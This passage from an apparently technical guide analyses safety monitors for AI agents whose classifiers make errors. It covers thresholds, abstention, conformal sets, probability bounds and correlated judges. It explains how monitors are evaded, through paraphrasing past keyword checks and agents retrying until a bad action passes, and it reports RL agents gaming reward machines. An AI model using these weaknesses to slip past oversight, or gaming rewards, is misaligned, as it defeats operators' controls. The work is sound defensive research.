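A probabilistic model checker, such as the free programs PRISM and Storm, can then calculate the probability that a run of the chain satisfies the formula. Badithela and colleagues prove that this probability equals the probability that the car itself satisfies the formula. The proof assumes that classification errors are the only source of chance in the system and that the matrix gives their probabilities at each step.

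For the office agent, a model checker could calculate the chance that a 50-step run, starting with the policy closed, ever reaches "open, recorded closed". That chance is 3.6%. The summed bound for the same run is 50 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 5%, so the chain gives a tighter figure, but it needs extra assumptions.

In the car example, the road is a row of 65 cells, and the pavement is next to cell 57. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there if there is only an object or nothing, and must not stop at any earlier cell. It can change its speed by at most one unit per step. When a pedestrian is present, the classifier reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, an object with probability 2/15, and nothing with probability 3/15.

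If the car starts at its top speed of 10, it has to slow down at every step to stop in time. The labels "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down, but "nothing" makes it keep its speed up. The car therefore stops correctly only if the classifier returns "pedestrian" or "object" at each of the first nine steps and "pedestrian" at the last:

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

The paper prints this result as 0.895, but the decimal point is misplaced. The car stops for the pedestrian about 9% of the time, not 90%.

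The 9% figure also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. The car is looking at the same pedestrian throughout, so its errors are probably somewhat correlated. If the classifier returned the same label at all ten steps, the car would stop correctly with probability 10/15, or 67%. The consistency proof doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, because it applies to a system whose errors are independent by definition.

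Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and its precision, the share of "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Engineers often maximise recall for safety. In the example, higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also to stop when nobody was there, which broke another requirement. Maximising either measure could not satisfy all the requirements. The cautious classifier in the table of assumptions above has the same problem, since it lets almost no forbidden sends through but blocks 40% of the allowed ones.

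Their analysis covers only environments that stay the same for the whole run. In an agent's run, which atoms are true changes from step to step, so the designer also needs to know how often this happens. The four-state model accounts for these changes with the probabilities of reading personal data and of confirming, which an operator can estimate from labelled logs.

### Later extensions

Later work applied the method to systems whose true state changes. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. They built confusion matrices from 11,108 images and combined them with a model of the aircraft's movement. They used PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far. They assumed that the images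 were independent samples and that the kind of images the system receives would not change over time.

A confusion matrix is only an estimate, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final probability. PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, but the program for confidence intervals could not analyse more than four within two hours.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the intervals into the Markov model instead, replacing each probability with an interval. The model checker then finds the lowest and highest chance of satisfying the formula over all values in these intervals. If the model has n intervals and each fails to contain its true value with probability at most α/n, then by the union bound they all contain their true values with probability at least 1 − α.

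This matters for the office policy when the test set is small. With the rates from the earlier confusion matrix, 10% misses and 2% false alarms, 4.6% of forbidden sends pass in the four-state model. But that matrix contained only 50 true cases, so the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 19.9%. False alarms help correct misses in this model, so the cautious choice is the lower limit on their rate, about 1.3%. With these two values, about 11% of forbidden sends pass. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the 11% is an upper limit with at least 90% confidence, if the model's other assumptions are right.

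A confidence interval covers only the average rate within a category. Cleaveland and colleagues modelled a car's obstacle detector, which works better at some distances than at others, so they divided the distances into bands. They widened each band's interval by an estimate of how much the detection rate varies within that band. Their guarantee holds only if this estimate is large enough.

In a driving simulator, the car crashed in 330 of 500 test runs. The full method's ranges contained the measured crash rate at every band width tested. A later version of Badithela and colleagues' method, which uses a confusion matrix for each distance band but no confidence intervals, did not capture that rate at any width. Error rates can also vary within a category such as "customer emails", where the miss rate may be low for forms and high for free prose.

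One remedy is to use several confusion matrices. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) returned to the Boeing system and found that it estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25% of images in bright light but only 53.87% in the dark. A single matrix would not describe either condition accurately. They built a Markov chain for each condition and derived rules for calculating an upper limit on the chance of failure under any sequence of conditions, so the designer need not know in advance when the light will change. An agent's operator could similarly measure separate error rates for emails, spreadsheets and chat messages, then calculate a limit on the chance of failure that holds whatever order the agent reads them in.

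Researchers have also applied probabilistic model checking to agents based on language models, but for a different purpose. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain of an agent's behaviour and uses it during a run to calculate how likely the agent is to satisfy a safety requirement from then on. Its test cases are self-driving cars and household robots. To calculate how often an agent's violations go unnoticed, an operator needs both a Markov chain of the agent's behaviour and a confusion matrix of the classifier's errors, and the two may not be separable. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so rates measured on one agent do not in general apply to another. If the operator replaces the agent's underlying model, the new agent may write and select different text, and the classifier's old miss rate may no longer apply.

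## Acting on labels that may be wrong

In the six-step run, the agent reads a second customer's file at step 5 and tries to email an outside address at step 6. Suppose the classifier scores that file 0.3 for personal data and its scores are calibrated, so about 30% of files with this score contain personal data. The gateway has to allow the email, block it or ask someone. The simplest method immediately turns the score into a yes or no, which discards the uncertainty. Other methods keep the uncertainty for longer, some of them through to the verdict, but they need more data or stronger assumptions.

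### Setting a threshold from costs

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the file "no personal data" and the email goes out. That threshold makes sense only if leaking personal data is no worse than blocking a harmless email.

Let q be the probability that the email would break the policy, M the cost of letting a forbidden email through, and F the cost of blocking an allowed one. On average, allowing the email costs q × M and blocking it costs (1 − q) × F. Blocking is cheaper if

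q × M > (1 − q) × F, which means q > F / (F + M)

If a leak is 20 times as bad as a needless block, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The file's score is far above that, so the gateway should block the email.

For a permission atom, the consequences of the two errors are reversed. If a language model labels *confirm* from the chat, a false "true" causes the leak, so the labeller should return "true" only when the probability is above M / (F + M), or about 95%. An atom with both roles needs two labels, one from each cut-off.

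These costs apply to verdicts, whereas a threshold acts on labels, and one wrong label can affect several emails or none. A designer can allow for this by comparing thresholds in a model of whole runs. Suppose the cautious classifier in the four-state model is the ordinary one with a lower threshold. Out of 1,000 attempted emails, the model gives:

| | Ordinary threshold (5% misses, 1% false alarms) | Lower threshold (1% misses, 5% false alarms) |
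|---|---|---|
| Forbidden emails sent | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Allowed emails blocked | 84 | 285 |

The lower threshold prevents about 7 leaks and causes about 200 more needless blocks, so it is worth using only if a leak is at least 28 times as bad as a needless block. If a leak is only 20 times as bad, the designer should keep the ordinary threshold. Counting wrong labels instead of wrong verdicts would put the break-even ratio at about 47 to 1, which is too high because many of the extra false alarms come when the monitor has already recorded the policy as open, so they cause no new blocks.

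A threshold requires no change to the monitor, and the error rates measured at that threshold can be used directly in the calculations for whole runs. But with a threshold, the monitor treats a file that scored 0.06 exactly like one that scored 0.99.

### Letting the labeller abstain

A labeller with two thresholds can return "unknown" for scores between them. Expected losses can be used to set these thresholds too. Suppose asking a person carries a loss of A and the answer is always right. Asking has a lower expected loss than allowing the email if A < q × M, and a lower expected loss than blocking it if A < (1 − q) × F. With M = 20, F = 1 and A = 0.2, the gateway should allow the email if q is below 1%, block it if q is above 80%, and ask in between. The file at step 5 falls in the middle range.

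The monitor then needs rules for combining "unknown" with other values:

- "not φ" is unknown if φ is unknown.
- "φ and ψ" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and unknown otherwise.
- "φ or ψ" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and unknown otherwise.

The rules for the temporal operators follow from these. The office policy is open now if *pd* holds now, or if it was open before and *confirm* does not hold now, so an unknown *pd* at step 5 makes the stored bit unknown. If the user then confirms, the bit becomes "no". If the agent instead reads a file that certainly contains personal data, it becomes "yes". Neither happens in the six-step run, so the verdict on the email at step 6 is also unknown. These rules sometimes return "unknown" when the answer is settled, as with "p or not p", which is always true. The symbolic method of Kallwies and colleagues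 avoids this by carrying each unknown label forward as a variable.

The gateway can wait to resolve an unknown label until a verdict depends on it. If the classifier had been unsure about the first file, at step 2, nobody would have needed to look at it, because the agent sent nothing before the user confirmed at step 4. When the gateway does need an answer, it has three options:

- **Assume the unsafe case.** It treats an unknown hazard atom as true and an unknown permission atom as false. This causes no leaks, but it blocks as many harmless emails as a low threshold would.
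- **Ask a stronger model.** The model can answer a narrow question about one file, as in Sapien.
- **Ask a person.** For the office policy, the natural question to the user is "May I send this?" A yes makes *confirm* true, so the agent may send the email whatever the file contains, and nobody has to decide *pd* at all.

Too many questions defeat the purpose of having an agent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that frequent approval prompts can cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

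Every definite verdict is correct if every definite label is correct. But letting the labeller abstain doesn't prevent confident errors, so engineers have to measure the miss rate of the definite labels and how often the labeller abstains.

### A monitor with four verdicts

A monitor can also keep track of which labels come from guesswork and show this in its verdict. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested such a monitor on simulated agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. It splits each rule into a spatial part (where aircraft and records may go), a temporal part (what must already have happened) and a part about the meaning of text. Each part returns one of four verdicts, listed here from best to worst:

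satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated, violated

The overall verdict is the worst of the three. A "presumably" verdict means the answer rests on a heuristic. For example, a record with an official marking certainly counts as casualty data, but an unmarked record that contains suspicious words only presumably does. The doubt here is about the label, whereas in a scale with similar names that Kauffman and colleagues describe, it is about what the agent will do later in the run.

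The operator decides what happens after a presumed violation. The default policy refuses only definite violations and refers presumed ones to a person, while the precautionary policy refuses both. In each of the two settings, Kekatos and colleagues tested nine attacks and nine harmless runs, with identical results:

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
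| None | 100% | 0% |
| A check of each call on its own, with no memory | 67% | 33% |
| All three parts, default policy | 11% | 0% |
| All three parts, precautionary policy | 0% | 0% |

The 11% is one of the nine attacks, on a record that only the text check had identified as casualty data. The default policy referred the call to a person, which the paper counts as a success for the attacker. With so few attacks, the true success rate under the precautionary policy could be as high as 29.9%. A larger test used 400 generated runs per setting, all variations on seven of the designed scenarios. The monitor missed no attacks and refused no harmless runs, and the upper limits on the true rates of these errors were 1.8% and 2.0%, respectively.

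None of this measures how the monitor would work with a real classifier. The text check only looks for words on a fixed list, and nobody has calibrated it, so "presumably" has no probability attached. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get past it by paraphrasing. The four verdicts show which hits are doubtful but don't reveal misses, because an unmarked record with none of the listed words doesn't count as casualty data, and the rules for such data never apply to it.

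Two further experiments let the agent react to refusals. In one, a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, received injected instructions. It reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. In harmless runs, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls. The other experiment replaced the language model with a simple planning program and simulated 400 runs. The monitor cut the share of runs with a violation from 77% to zero, but it also cut the share in which the agent delivered the record from 100% to 85%. No "presumably" verdict occurred in those 400 runs, so they don't test how well either policy works when labels are uncertain.

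Taking the worst verdict also means that several weak signs of a violation count no more than one. Adding up weak signs requires numbers.

### Label sets with a guaranteed coverage

Kekatos and colleagues suggest replacing their word list with a conformal classifier, but they did not test one. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into sets of labels that contain the correct label at a chosen rate. For *pd*, the set can be {true}, {false} or {true, false}, and the last works like "unknown".

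For a miss rate of at most α, the procedure is:

1. Collect n files that contain personal data and that the engineers have not used for training or tuning. Sort them by score.
2. Calculate k = α × (n + 1), rounded down, and let t be the k-th lowest score.
3. For a new file, put "true" in the set if the file scores t or higher.
4. To decide whether "false" belongs in the set, do the same with files that contain no personal data, counting down from the highest score.

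With 199 files of each kind and α = 5%, k is 10. Suppose the tenth-lowest score among the files with personal data is 0.12, and the tenth-highest among the files without it is 0.40. A file that scores 0.05 gets the set {false}, one that scores 0.9 gets {true}, and the file at step 5, which scores 0.3, gets both labels. With a very accurate classifier, some scores may qualify for neither label, and the gateway should treat this empty set as "unknown" too.

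The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If a new file with personal data comes from the same source as the 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The procedure leaves "true" out only if the new file takes one of the ten lowest places, and the chance of that is 10/200, or 5%. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is uncalibrated or poor, though a poor classifier will produce {true, false} very often.

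It requires the new case and the collected cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails when an attacker rewrites text until it scores low, when the traffic changes, or when an agent retries after a refusal.

Calibrating separately on true and false cases is essential when true cases are rare. Standard calibration pools all cases and guarantees only that a chosen share of all label sets, such as 95%, contain the correct label. If one file in 1,000 contains personal data, a labeller that always returned {false} would meet this guarantee but miss every file that does.

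The promised miss rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 files and α = 1%, t is the lowest of the 99 scores. The actual miss rate is then above 1% with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, and above 3% with probability 5%. The 99 cases are enough for a promise about the average, but the rule of three requires 300 because it gives 95% confidence that the particular classifier in use has a miss rate below 1%.

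Coverage shrinks over a run. If each set contains the correct label with probability 99%, the union bound gives the following limits for n sets:

| Number of labels | All sets correct, at least | All sets correct, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% |

To guarantee 95% over 50 labels, the engineers would have to set α to 0.1%, which takes at least 999 cases of each kind. The sets would also contain both labels more often, so people would have to answer more questions.

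Calibrating on whole runs avoids this loss. Suppose the engineers have 99 labelled runs in which the agent read personal data. For each run, they note the lowest score among the messages with personal data, and they set t to the fifth-lowest of these 99 scores. In a new run of the same kind, there is then a probability of at least 95% that all messages with personal data score at least t, however the errors within a run are related. If the gateway treats every score of at least t as "true" and the log is right about the other atoms, the one-sided error result implies that the monitor overlooks a violation in at most 5% of these runs. However, the threshold is lower, so the monitor raises more false alarms.

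### Carrying probability bounds to the verdict

An example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues shows how thresholds can lose information even when each label looks reasonable. A policy forbids an agent from calling an outside service if the call depends on a message that refers to a particular company. One call depends on two messages, and a classifier gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 that they refer to the company. With a threshold of 0.5, both labels are "false" and the policy allows the call. Yet the chance that at least one message refers to the company could be as high as 0.70.

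Their method therefore keeps the probabilities and applies a limit only to the final risk. The upper limits for combined facts have matching lower limits, which also hold however the facts are related. For two facts A and B with probabilities a and b:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

If facts A and B each have a probability of 0.9, the probability of "A and B" is between 0.8 and 0.9. Each fact is false in 10% of cases. If both are false in the same cases, "A and B" is true in the other 90%. If they are never false together, it is true in 80%. Assuming independence gives 0.81, close to the lower end. The probability of "A or B" is between 0.9 and 1.

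The engineer often knows each probability only as a range, for instance from a confidence interval on a personal-data detector's error rate. The engineer then computes the lower bounds from the lower ends of the ranges and the upper bounds from the upper ends. If the probability of A is between l and u, the probability of "not A" is between 1 − u and 1 − l.

When the agent proposes a tool call, the gateway pauses it and works out what would be true after the call. It calculates an upper bound on the probability of a violation and allows the call only if this bound is within a set limit. In the two-message example, the risk lies between 45% and 70%, so the gateway blocks the call if the limit is 50%. If the bound is higher than the true worst-case risk, the gateway may block a call unnecessarily, but it never allows one whose worst-case risk exceeds the limit. The 4.8% cut-off derived from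 costs can serve as the limit, applied once to the verdict instead of to every label.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues write policies in Datalog, a language of rules that derive new facts from known ones. For shell commands, the rules track which files are sensitive:

| Command | The resulting file is sensitive if |
|---|---|
| Copy a file | the original is sensitive |
| Merge two files | either of them is sensitive |
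| Redact a file | the original is sensitive and the redaction fails |
| Create an empty file | never |

The office policy fits the same scheme, because "open at step 6" means that either *pd* holds at step 6, or "open" held at step 5 and there is no confirmation at step 6. Each step of the run adds one such rule.

The method doesn't assume anything about how errors are related. An engineer who knows that certain errors are independent or tend to occur together can declare this, and the calculation will use it. For example, if one file in a folder is sensitive, the others may be more likely to be sensitive too. The method does require error rates that attackers cannot change and rules that describe every tool correctly. Correct rules are hard to provide for agents that write and run their own scripts, because nobody can write rules for a script that doesn't exist yet.

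The researchers also ran a monitor that applies a threshold to each fact, both in their test on recorded shell commands and in another on recorded tool calls from the ATBench benchmark. The table compares the two methods at three limits on the worst-case risk. "Justified" is the share of blocked runs that were too risky.

| Test set and limit | Bounds: risky runs blocked | Bounds: blocks justified | Thresholds: risky runs blocked | Thresholds: blocks justified |
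|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands, 20% | 100% | 100% | 71.6% | 98.6% |
| Shell commands, 50% | 100% | 100% | 70.2% | 100% |
| Shell commands, 80% | 100% | 100% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| Tool calls, 20% | 100% | 100% | 83.5% | 100% |
| Tool calls, 50% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Tool calls, 80% | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 94.9% |

The paper calls these two measures security and utility, but they describe only how accurately each monitor calculates risk, not how many real leaks it would stop. The researchers left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules because calculating the exact answer would have taken too long. The calculation averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run, which is fast enough for most tool calls.

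On long runs, where the upper bound can climb to 100%, the gateway would block everything or ask a person every time.

### Keeping a running belief

A monitor can avoid this growth if its designer is willing to assume how the errors are related. Instead of a range, it keeps a single probability for each of its possible states and updates these after every step. For the office policy, one number is enough: the probability b that the policy is open. If p is the probability that the current material contains personal data and c is the probability that the user is confirming, then

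new b = p + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × old b

For the six-step run, this gives:

| Step | Event | p | c | Belief that the policy is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens a price list | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | The agent reads a customer's file | 0.97 | 0 | 97.0% |
| 3 | The agent looks up an exchange rate | 0.001 | 0 | 97.0% |
| 4 | The user clicks to confirm | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | The agent reads a second customer's file | 0.3 | 0 | 30.0% |
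| 6 | The agent emails an outside address | 0 | 0 | 30.0% |

At step 6 the gateway compares 30% with the cut-off of 4.8% and blocks the email.

Small risks also add up. With the error rates of the four-state model, a message that the classifier doesn't flag still has about a 0.11% chance of containing personal data. After 45 such messages without a confirmation, the belief passes 4.8% and the gateway blocks the next email. The block is correct if the classifier's errors on the 45 messages are independent. If the messages are copies of one form, the true risk is still about 0.11% and the block is a mistake.

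Much of the research on such beliefs concerns reward machines. A reward machine resembles a monitor, but instead of reporting violations it tracks how far a robot has got with a task and rewards progress. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, extended their 2022 work on the gold-digging robot and compared three ways of tracking progress with an unreliable labeller:

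- **Hard labels.** The machine accepts each label as true.
- **Independent updating.** The machine keeps a belief and treats each label as new evidence, as in the formula above.
- **A learned predictor.** As in the 2022 work, a neural network estimates the machine's state from the whole history.

The agents learned to exploit the weaknesses of the first two methods. In a driving task, the agent had only a forward-facing camera, so it could not see the traffic light when it reversed through the junction. With hard labels, it often ran the red light in reverse, because the machine never recorded an offence. The 2022 work had already shown the flaw in independent updating. With that method, a cleaning agent often stayed in the hallway while its belief that the chores were done rose by itself.

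The learned predictor performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four test environments. Li and colleagues also prove that in some environments where the agent cannot see everything relevant, neither of the other methods can produce the correct belief, even with the best possible labeller. But outside the simple gold-digging task, training the predictor took 2,000 practice runs per environment, with the machine's true state labelled at every step. An operator would need a similar set of labelled agent runs for each policy, because each predictor estimates the state of one particular machine.

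Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use independent updating and show how to get the probabilities from measured error rates. In one of their examples, a robot looks for coffee in an office of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. When the sensor reports coffee, Bayes' rule gives

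(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The robot's belief that it has collected coffee rises to 65%, not 99%, because coffee machines are rare. If the robot stays on the same square and the sensor reports coffee twice more, the same flaw raises the belief to 88% and then 96%. Parac and colleagues list this as a limitation but report that it had little effect in their experiments.

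They also compared belief updating with thresholds. Each time a sensor reported an event, there was an 80% chance that it had happened. The robot learned its task with a threshold of 0.7, which accepted every report, but learned nothing with a threshold of 0.9, which rejected every report. Belief updating worked without any threshold to tune. These robots had to learn the reward machine as well as the task, which a policy monitor doesn't have to do, so the results don't carry over directly. Longer tasks were much harder to learn. With sensors at 80%, performance began to fall when the robot had to visit four places in order, and it dropped sharply at five.

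In another test, even a correct, hand-written machine ended some runs too early, because several sensors were noisy and each step added a little to the belief that the robot had finished. A policy of the form "no X until Y" has the same weakness. If each chat message has a 0.5% chance of being the user's consent, the belief in consent reaches 39% after 100 messages, even though the user may never have agreed to anything. Permissions that expire, or a confirmation button, also help here.

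### Weighing rules instead of labels

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, also use probabilities, but theirs express how much each rule matters. ShieldAgent is a language-model agent that checks the actions of other agents. It extracts rules from policy documents, writes them in temporal logic and groups them by the kind of action they restrict. For each proposed action, it gives every relevant atom the value true or false by searching the history, asking a model yes-or-no questions or calling a content-moderation service. It then combines the rules in a Markov logic network, a model in which each rule has a weight and a situation is more probable the more weight its satisfied rules have:

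P(situation) = exp(sum of the weights of the satisfied rules) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent compares the situation in which the agent acts with the one in which it doesn't, and allows the action if

P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε

where the operator chooses ε.

Suppose the only relevant rule forbids sending an email while the office policy is open, and the labels imply that it is open. If the rule's weight is 2, sending has a probability of 12% and not sending has 88%, a difference of −0.76. If the weight is 0.1, the probabilities are 47.5% and 52.5%, a difference of −0.05. With ε = −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the email in the first case and allows it in the second. It learns the weights from runs labelled safe or unsafe, so a vague or badly extracted rule can end up with little influence.

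This calculation does not account for uncertainty about a label. If the model labels the file at step 5 as containing no personal data, the rule counts as fully satisfied, whatever its weight. Training may give a lower weight to a rule whose atoms are often wrong, but that lower weight applies equally to clear and doubtful files.

On about 3,000 recorded web-agent runs, ShieldAgent judged 90.4% correctly when attackers had manipulated the agent's memory and 91.7% when they had manipulated the web pages. Its false-alarm rates were 5.6% and 4.0%. GPT-4o, asked about each rule separately, was right about 82% of the time, with false-alarm rates of 18.1% and 15.0%. The comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because ShieldAgent also has its own tools, a memory of earlier checks and specially trained models. ShieldAgent took more than 30 seconds per run.

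When ShieldAgent checked a web agent's actions live and gave it feedback, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 46.8% to 65.3% on a shopping site and from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a site for software projects. About a third of the completed shopping tasks and half of the GitLab ones still broke a rule.

### Choosing a method

A gateway can combine these methods, for example by calculating probability bounds and asking a person only when the upper bound exceeds the limit.

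| Method | When to use it | What it guarantees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set from costs | One label usually decides the verdict, and few scores are doubtful | The error rates measured at that threshold | Doubtful labels look certain |
| Abstention | Someone can answer before the action has to happen | Correct definite verdicts, if all definite labels are correct | Interruptions, and no protection from confident errors |
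| Four verdicts | A policy combines reliable records with heuristics that nobody has measured | A heuristic alone never produces a definite "violated" | Weak signs do not add up |
| Conformal label sets | Engineers have hundreds of recent labelled cases, and no attacker is choosing the text | A chosen miss rate, on average | More "unknown" labels, especially on long runs |
| Probability bounds | The verdict depends on several doubtful facts whose errors may be related | The calculated risk is never too low, if the input ranges and rules are right | Needless blocks on long runs |
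| Running belief | Runs are long, and errors are close to independent | The correct probability, if the scores are calibrated and the errors independent | Repeated material counts as new evidence |
| Weighted rules | The rules themselves are vague or of unequal importance | Nothing about wrong labels | Needs labelled runs for training |

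## Keeping the error rates valid and stating the guarantee

Every calculation so far has used error rates measured on one sample of messages from one agent, with one version of the classifier. These rates can change after deployment. Even rates that stay correct can be misleading, because errors that occur together can do far more harm than the same number of scattered errors.

### Errors that coincide

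Suppose the operator of the office agent adds a second classifier and sets *pd* to true if either one finds personal data. A message then slips through only if both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance of such a shared error as

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. For two classifiers that each miss 5% of true cases:

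| Correlation ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.26 | 1.5% |
| 0.36 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 5% |

The two middle correlations are averages from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activations of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. The correlation was 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. Yet pairs from different families accepted almost as many false claims together (8.9% against 9.8%), because large differences in accuracy between models mattered more than family. Correlation matters more when the classifiers are accurate. If two classifiers each have a 5% miss rate and their correlation is 0.26, both miss the same case about 1.5% of the time, and the correlation accounts for about 1.2 of those 1.5 percentage points.

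Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes carried about as much information as

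9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, and more accurate models did so more often. Adding judges can even make a wrong majority more likely if most of them share a blind spot, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026).

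*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains why each extra check helps less than the one before. The wrong answers that pass one check are mostly those that such checks have trouble detecting, so the next check catches a smaller share of them. In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong, each check on its own accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, whereas a calculation that assumes independence gives 0.24%. These numbers come from a mathematical model, not from real checkers.

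*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that correlated failures only make a safety calculation too cautious. This is true of its design, in which every layer has to work, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs. With backup checks, correlated failures make the calculation too optimistic, because the system fails only when all the checks fail together.

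Han recommends checks that use different evidence. For the office agent, it is therefore better to pair the classifier with a mark on the customer folder than with a second language model that reads the same text. The mark can also be wrong, but its errors don't depend on how the text is worded.

### Changes in traffic, models and policy

A detector can miss far more in financial text than in medical text, as tests of OpenAI's Privacy Filter showed. If engineers test an agent on patient letters and a hospital's finance office then starts using it, the measured miss rate may be far below the real one from the first day.

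The running system has no true labels that would reveal this, but Cheng and colleagues list four indirect signs of errors in image recognition, and each has a counterpart here:

- **Disagreement with another source.** The classifier finds no personal data in a file from the folder of patient records.
- **Conflict with known facts.** It finds none in a text that contains a valid card number next to a name.
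- **Inconsistency over time.** It labels the same file differently on two readings.
- **Unusual activity inside the network.** The text produces a pattern of activations that the training data never produced.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a stronger agent model can raise the miss rate because its wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. It recommends measuring a checker's error rates again whenever the model changes. Engineers should do this with the new agent's own mistakes. Han cites a test of 14 open models, which overlooked 64.5% of their own errors on average but caught the same errors when these came from outside. For the contracts of Bensalem and colleagues, the structure remains valid after a model update, but engineers have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. Similarly, the proof about the office agent's monitor holds after any change of model, but engineers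 have to repeat all the measurements.

Changes to the policy can also invalidate the error rates. If the operator rewrites the definition of *pd*, the old reference labels still follow the previous definition. Even switching a policy from LOG_ONLY to ENFORCE changes the traffic, because the agent now receives refusals and reacts to them. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that error rates and unguarded runs are not enough to determine how well a guard will work. The proof compares two agents that behave identically without a guard and have the same classifier. After a refusal, one stops and the other proposes a new violation.

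Ray also ran 389 tasks both with and without a guard. With one guard model, 29 attacks succeeded only when the guard was off and 22 succeeded only when it was on, so most of the benefit disappeared. A much stricter guard, which blocked 78% of calls in a larger test, did better. With that guard, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was off and 5 only when it was on. Engineers therefore need to measure again after enforcement starts, on runs in which the agent sees the guard's refusals.

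### When a blocked agent tries again

Refusals do most damage to the calculation when the agent keeps trying. Suppose that on some task 99% of the agent's proposals are bad, perhaps because of a planted instruction. The classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On one attempt:

- a bad action passes with probability b = 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95%
- a good action passes with probability a = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99%

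In the other 94% of cases the gateway blocks the proposal. If the agent then makes new proposals until one passes, something eventually will, after about 17 attempts on average. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that with independent attempts the accepted proposal is bad with probability

b / (a + b) = 0.0495 / 0.0594 ≈ 83%

The classifier is no worse than before. The agent has simply given it many more chances to make a mistake. A limit of k attempts reduces the risk to (1 − (1 − a − b)ᵏ) × b / (a + b):

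| Attempts allowed | A bad action passes | A good action passes | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95% | 0.99% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 2.8% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 7.6% | 54.2% |
| No limit | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

A limit reduces how many actions are accepted on such a task, but at every limit five out of six accepted actions are bad.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers varied sharply between the stages of a task, so a single error rate did not describe their data. If the classifier gives every rewording of a bad email the same label, retrying doesn't make the email more likely to pass, and the risk stays at 4.95%. If each refusal helps the agent find a wording that passes, the risk rises faster than in the table.

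One small experiment shows both possibilities. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two models each attempted 72 tasks and retried whenever an automatic check rejected an answer. More thorough tests later graded all the answers. For the model Ornith, 17 of the 54 first answers that passed the check were wrong, compared with 8 of the 15 retried answers that passed. For Gemma, the figures were 9 of 49 and 2 of 13, so retries made no clear difference.

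Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that sampling more answers cannot reduce a checker's rate of false acceptances. When they counted the harm from wrong answers that passed the checker, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

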